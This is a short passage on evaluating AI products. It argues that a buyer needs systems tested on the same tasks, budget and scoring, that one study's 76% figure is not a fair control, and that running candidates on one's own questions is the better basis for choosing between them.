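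A buyer also needs both systems tested on the same tasks, with the same budget and scoring, so Study B's 76% is no better a control for her than for a researcher. It may help her decide which products to try, but to choose between them she should run them on a sample of her own questions. Results for the models themselves are also useful if she plans to build her own harness or change the model in it later.
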